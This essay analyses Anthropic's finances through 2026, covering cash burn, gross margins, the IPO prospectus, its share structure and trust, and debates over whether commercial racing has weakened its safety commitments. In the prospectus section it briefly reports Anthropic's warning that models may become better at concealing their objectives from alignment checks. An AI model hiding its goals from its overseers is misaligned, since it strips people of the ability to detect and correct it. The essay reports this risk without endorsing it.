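Anthropic's remaining cash allows a rough check on the $5.6 billion burn figure for 2024. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand, so the company had used about $10 billion since its founding. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $6.6 billion in the first nine months. Adding either amount back puts the cash used before 2026 at roughly $14 billion to $17 billion. That total is consistent with a burn of $5.6 billion in 2024, but also with one of $3 billion.

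### Gross margins

Two leaked gross margins conflict even more sharply. The Information reported a margin of 50% to 55% for December 2023, which means Anthropic spent $45 to $50 on direct costs for every $100 of sales. In a later article on missed forecasts, The Information gave a margin of minus 94% for 2024. At that margin, Anthropic spent $194 on direct costs for every $100 of sales, or about $740 million in total on revenue of $381 million.

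If both figures used the same definition, direct costs per dollar of sales roughly quadrupled while sales grew more than tenfold. That would be odd, because a company with more customers can usually keep its servers busier. It could have happened if Anthropic reserved a lot of capacity in 2024 before it had customers to use it. The December 2023 figure also covers only one month, which may have been unusually good.

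A change of definition seems more likely to me than a collapse of the business, but I can't confirm it from the public record. The earlier margin may have covered only the computing for paying customers, while the later one may have also included computing for free Claude users. Amazon's share of sales can't explain the difference. Even if the 2024 figure counted that share as a direct cost equal to 25% to 50% of revenue, removing it would leave a margin of minus 69% to minus 44%.

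Anthropic first aimed for a 2025 gross margin of 50%, but that December it lowered its forecast to 40%, according to The Information. OpenAI missed its own target by more, with a margin of 33% instead of the forecast 46%. The Information attributed OpenAI's shortfall to the rising cost of cloud servers.

The filing allows at least a partial check. Kahn reported from it that the cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, which implies about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025. Combined with revenue, these costs imply a gross margin of about 12% in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026. Palazzolo's headline also gives 85%.

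To reach a 40% margin for all of 2025, Anthropic needed about 49% in the second half. That is almost exactly halfway between 12% and 85%, so the lowered forecast looks realistic. The original goal of 50% would have required about 63% in the second half. This assumes that Anthropic calculated costs the same way in its forecasts and its prospectus.

Counting cloud sales gross makes little difference to the 85% margin. If net counting cut revenue by 10% and left direct costs unchanged, the margin would still be about 84%. It matters more that the margin leaves out costs other than serving customers, such as training new models. By Sacra's figures, these made up most of the roughly $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

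A high gross margin doesn't mean that Anthropic makes a profit. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic had rented $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost more than its long-term ones.

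## What the reports added to the argument over a safety-focused company racing commercially

The Information's reports showed that Anthropic was growing quickly and planned to grow much faster. But few of Anthropic's critics in the AI safety community seem to have relied on those figures, and none of the site's main reports on Anthropic's finances showed the company changing a safety decision to earn more money. Better evidence came from other leaks, Anthropic's policies and the prospectus.

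### Anthropic's reasons for competing

Anthropic made its case in *Core views on AI safety*, which it published on March 8, 2023, the day Clark reported the Spark round. It starts from the claim that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge the answer. Safety researchers therefore need frontier models, the most capable of their time. Building these costs more than research grants are likely to cover, so in practice a company needs investors and customers.

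Anthropic also hopes to influence its rivals. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Dario Amodei told Time that he hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. The company calls this a "race to the top".

In the 2023 post, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research on large models could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers far behind. As its one example of restraint, it said it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once other public models had narrowed the gap. By this account, Anthropic gave up an early lead, though it had few customers to lose at the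 time.

Critics answer that a strong competitor makes everyone move faster. If Anthropic releases a better model, OpenAI and Google may lose customers, so they have a reason to release their next models sooner. Investors add to the pressure, because a company that misses its sales forecasts will find it harder to raise money. Amodei himself warned, in a leaked message to staff about raising money from Gulf states, that the hope of future investment could give investors "some soft power". He proposed seeing how much the company could raise without conditions and refusing any that investors asked for.

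Much of the disagreement is about what rivals would have done without Anthropic. If they would have moved just as fast, the company adds safety research without doing much to speed up the race. It is also hard to show that Anthropic's example changed anyone's behavior. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's two roles, points out that large labs facing similar regulators may have developed them independently.

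The Information's figures help in judging whether Anthropic was large enough to make OpenAI move faster. In autumn 2023, Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $100 million and could hardly have forced OpenAI to hurry. The Information reported that by July 2025 Anthropic had passed $4 billion and OpenAI had just passed $10 billion. The comparison is rough because the two companies count cloud sales differently. A competitor of that size could still plausibly affect OpenAI's plans, though the figures don't show that Anthropic did.

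### Who used The Information's figures

The press used The Information's reports mainly to describe a business contest. Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025) relayed The Information's forecast and described Anthropic as "racing to catch up" with OpenAI. Reuters meant a race for customers and revenue, and drew no conclusion about safety.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site whose short summaries appear to be machine-written, connects Anthropic's finances to safety in two summaries. *Anthropic projects $70B in revenue by 2028* treats the November 2025 forecast as relevant to safety funding and to how quickly companies deploy new capabilities. *Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Projection as Revenue Skyrockets* suggests that economic pressure can indirectly influence safety spending and release decisions. Both points are reasonable, but they would apply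 to almost any AI company with high costs, and neither summary identifies a decision that Anthropic made differently.

The Information's reporters mostly wrote about Anthropic as a business. In their July 2025 newsletter, Palazzolo and Amir Efrati argued that readers should take the revenue forecasts seriously. They wrote that "the race is on" in coding tools, where Anthropic's Claude Code competed with Cursor, which was also an Anthropic customer. The site also covered governance in Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, which described the trust that controls some of the company's board seats.

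The long critical posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the safety community debates, drew mainly on Anthropic's lobbying on AI bills, changes to its scaling policy, and what its leaders had told early supporters, rather than on The Information's reports. The paywall may be part of the reason. Revenue figures also did little to support the posts' main accusation, that Anthropic had broken promises, because the company had never promised to stay small.

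### The 2023 pitch and Claude 3

Two of the best-known disputes did not start with The Information. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on the investor presentation for the funding round Spark was leading. Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best models at the time and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

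Clark had already reported the lead investor and the price of the same round, but critics focused on the presentation because it described a strategy. Anthropic was telling investors that the leading companies would stay ahead permanently, which is a reason to hurry. Some readers were less alarmed and thought the company was only keeping pace with OpenAI. Because the presentation was a sales document, the claim may overstate what the founders believed. Even so, the leaked presentation was more useful to the argument over safety than a leaked valuation would have been.

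The second dispute followed the release of Claude 3 in March 2024. Anthropic presented its largest version, Opus, as an advance on the best existing models. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen had left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Branwen thought the company would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. Some employees replied that this had been a general aim at the time, not an explicit commitment.

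The 2023 post partly supports both sides. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and gave the delayed release of Claude as an example of care, but it did not promise to release only weaker models. Financial leaks can't settle what Amodei said in private. Amazon paid the second part of its first investment in the same month that Claude 3 came out, but the timing alone is no evidence that Amazon's money affected the release.

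### What would show that money changed a safety decision

High targets and fast growth show commercial ambition, which Amodei has never hidden. He told Fortune in late 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", and *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) repeated the quote when the company filed to go public. To show that ambition had changed a safety decision, a report would need more specific evidence, such as a release date that managers moved forward to meet a sales target, a test they cut short, or a safeguard they weakened because customers disliked it.

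None of The Information's main funding and revenue reports contained anything like this. The closest was Gardizy's November 2024 article on Amazon's chips, which described Amazon using its investment to influence an important technical choice. If Amazon could do that, it might also have been able to influence a release. But the choice of chip is not a safety decision, and the article gave no sign that Amazon had asked for influence over a release.

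Stronger evidence appeared in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), Anthropic ended its policy of pausing development when an internal review classified a model as dangerous. The company cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, and its new policy let it release models comparable to those its competitors had already deployed. A digest is a thin source for such an important change, but this is the right type of evidence because it identifies a specific safeguard, a change that weakened it, and the company's stated reason. However, competitive pressure is broader than the need for revenue, since a company with no sales targets could also decide that pausing alone would only give less careful rivals the lead.

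Anthropic also refused that month to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. So the company sometimes accepts a commercial loss over how people use its models, but this is weaker evidence about whether it would accept one by delaying a release.

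Enforcing its usage policies also costs Anthropic money, which gives it a financial reason to look less hard for violations. Nolan reported that the company estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating those policies. For the first nine months of the year, that share would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic did, however, find and disclose these violations.

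### The trust and the shareholders

Anthropic's main institutional reply to the critics is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic described it in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an independent body of five people with no financial stake, who would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The idea is that directors who don't owe their seats to investors can put safety ahead of profit.

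But a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would rise over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the details. Without knowing the required majority, outsiders couldn't rule out that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could reach it. Fortune (June 2026) covered a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but also noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

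The prospectus answered some of these questions. This table combines information from its cover pages and from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Share class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
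| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to release models faster, even if they all vote together, and Amazon and Google have almost no votes. Stein-Perlman's worry about those two companies therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2024.

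The trust is still not the final authority. Mowshowitz reads its powers as subject to being overruled by the founders and employees together, and he considers it a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

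For now, the founders matter most, and they have a large financial interest. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Their special share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days, and the trust would then become more important.

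Limits on votes also don't remove the pressure that comes from contracts, such as Google's revenue targets and the minimum payments to cloud suppliers.

Anthropic's computing commitments weaken another reply to the critics, that revenue makes the company more independent. Revenue has reduced its need to accept investors' conditions, but it now depends more on continued sales. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, about six times its cash. It could probably afford to delay one model by a few months, but a long delay would be much harder.

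### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic acknowledged the conflict in its risk warnings to investors. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company said that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warned that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

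Companies list many possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't show that the harm has happened. Mills called the company's risk factors the wildest in IPO history. Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, thought it was downplaying the danger.

Many employees joined Anthropic because of its safety mission. If they come to feel that the company isn't living up to its values, morale could fall and some could leave. This gives them some power over the founders, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. That power is limited, since employees who are paid partly in shares lose money if they hurt the company.

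Some employees have left anyway, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quoted Coxon's warning on resigning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of its listing in November. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. One resignation and a few interviews don't show how most of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees feel.

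### Amodei's calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would favor itself.

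Supporters can see the calls as an application of the 2023 argument that a company at the front has enough influence to ask for rules that would bind everyone. Safety critics have a different complaint from that of Sacks. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus, before the November plan, that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators in its offices but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also read its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, a practice the protesters wanted to ban. Anthropic's position is consistent, since slowing down alone could leave it behind the frontier, but it also lets the company keep racing for as long as its rivals or the government refuse to agree to a slowdown.
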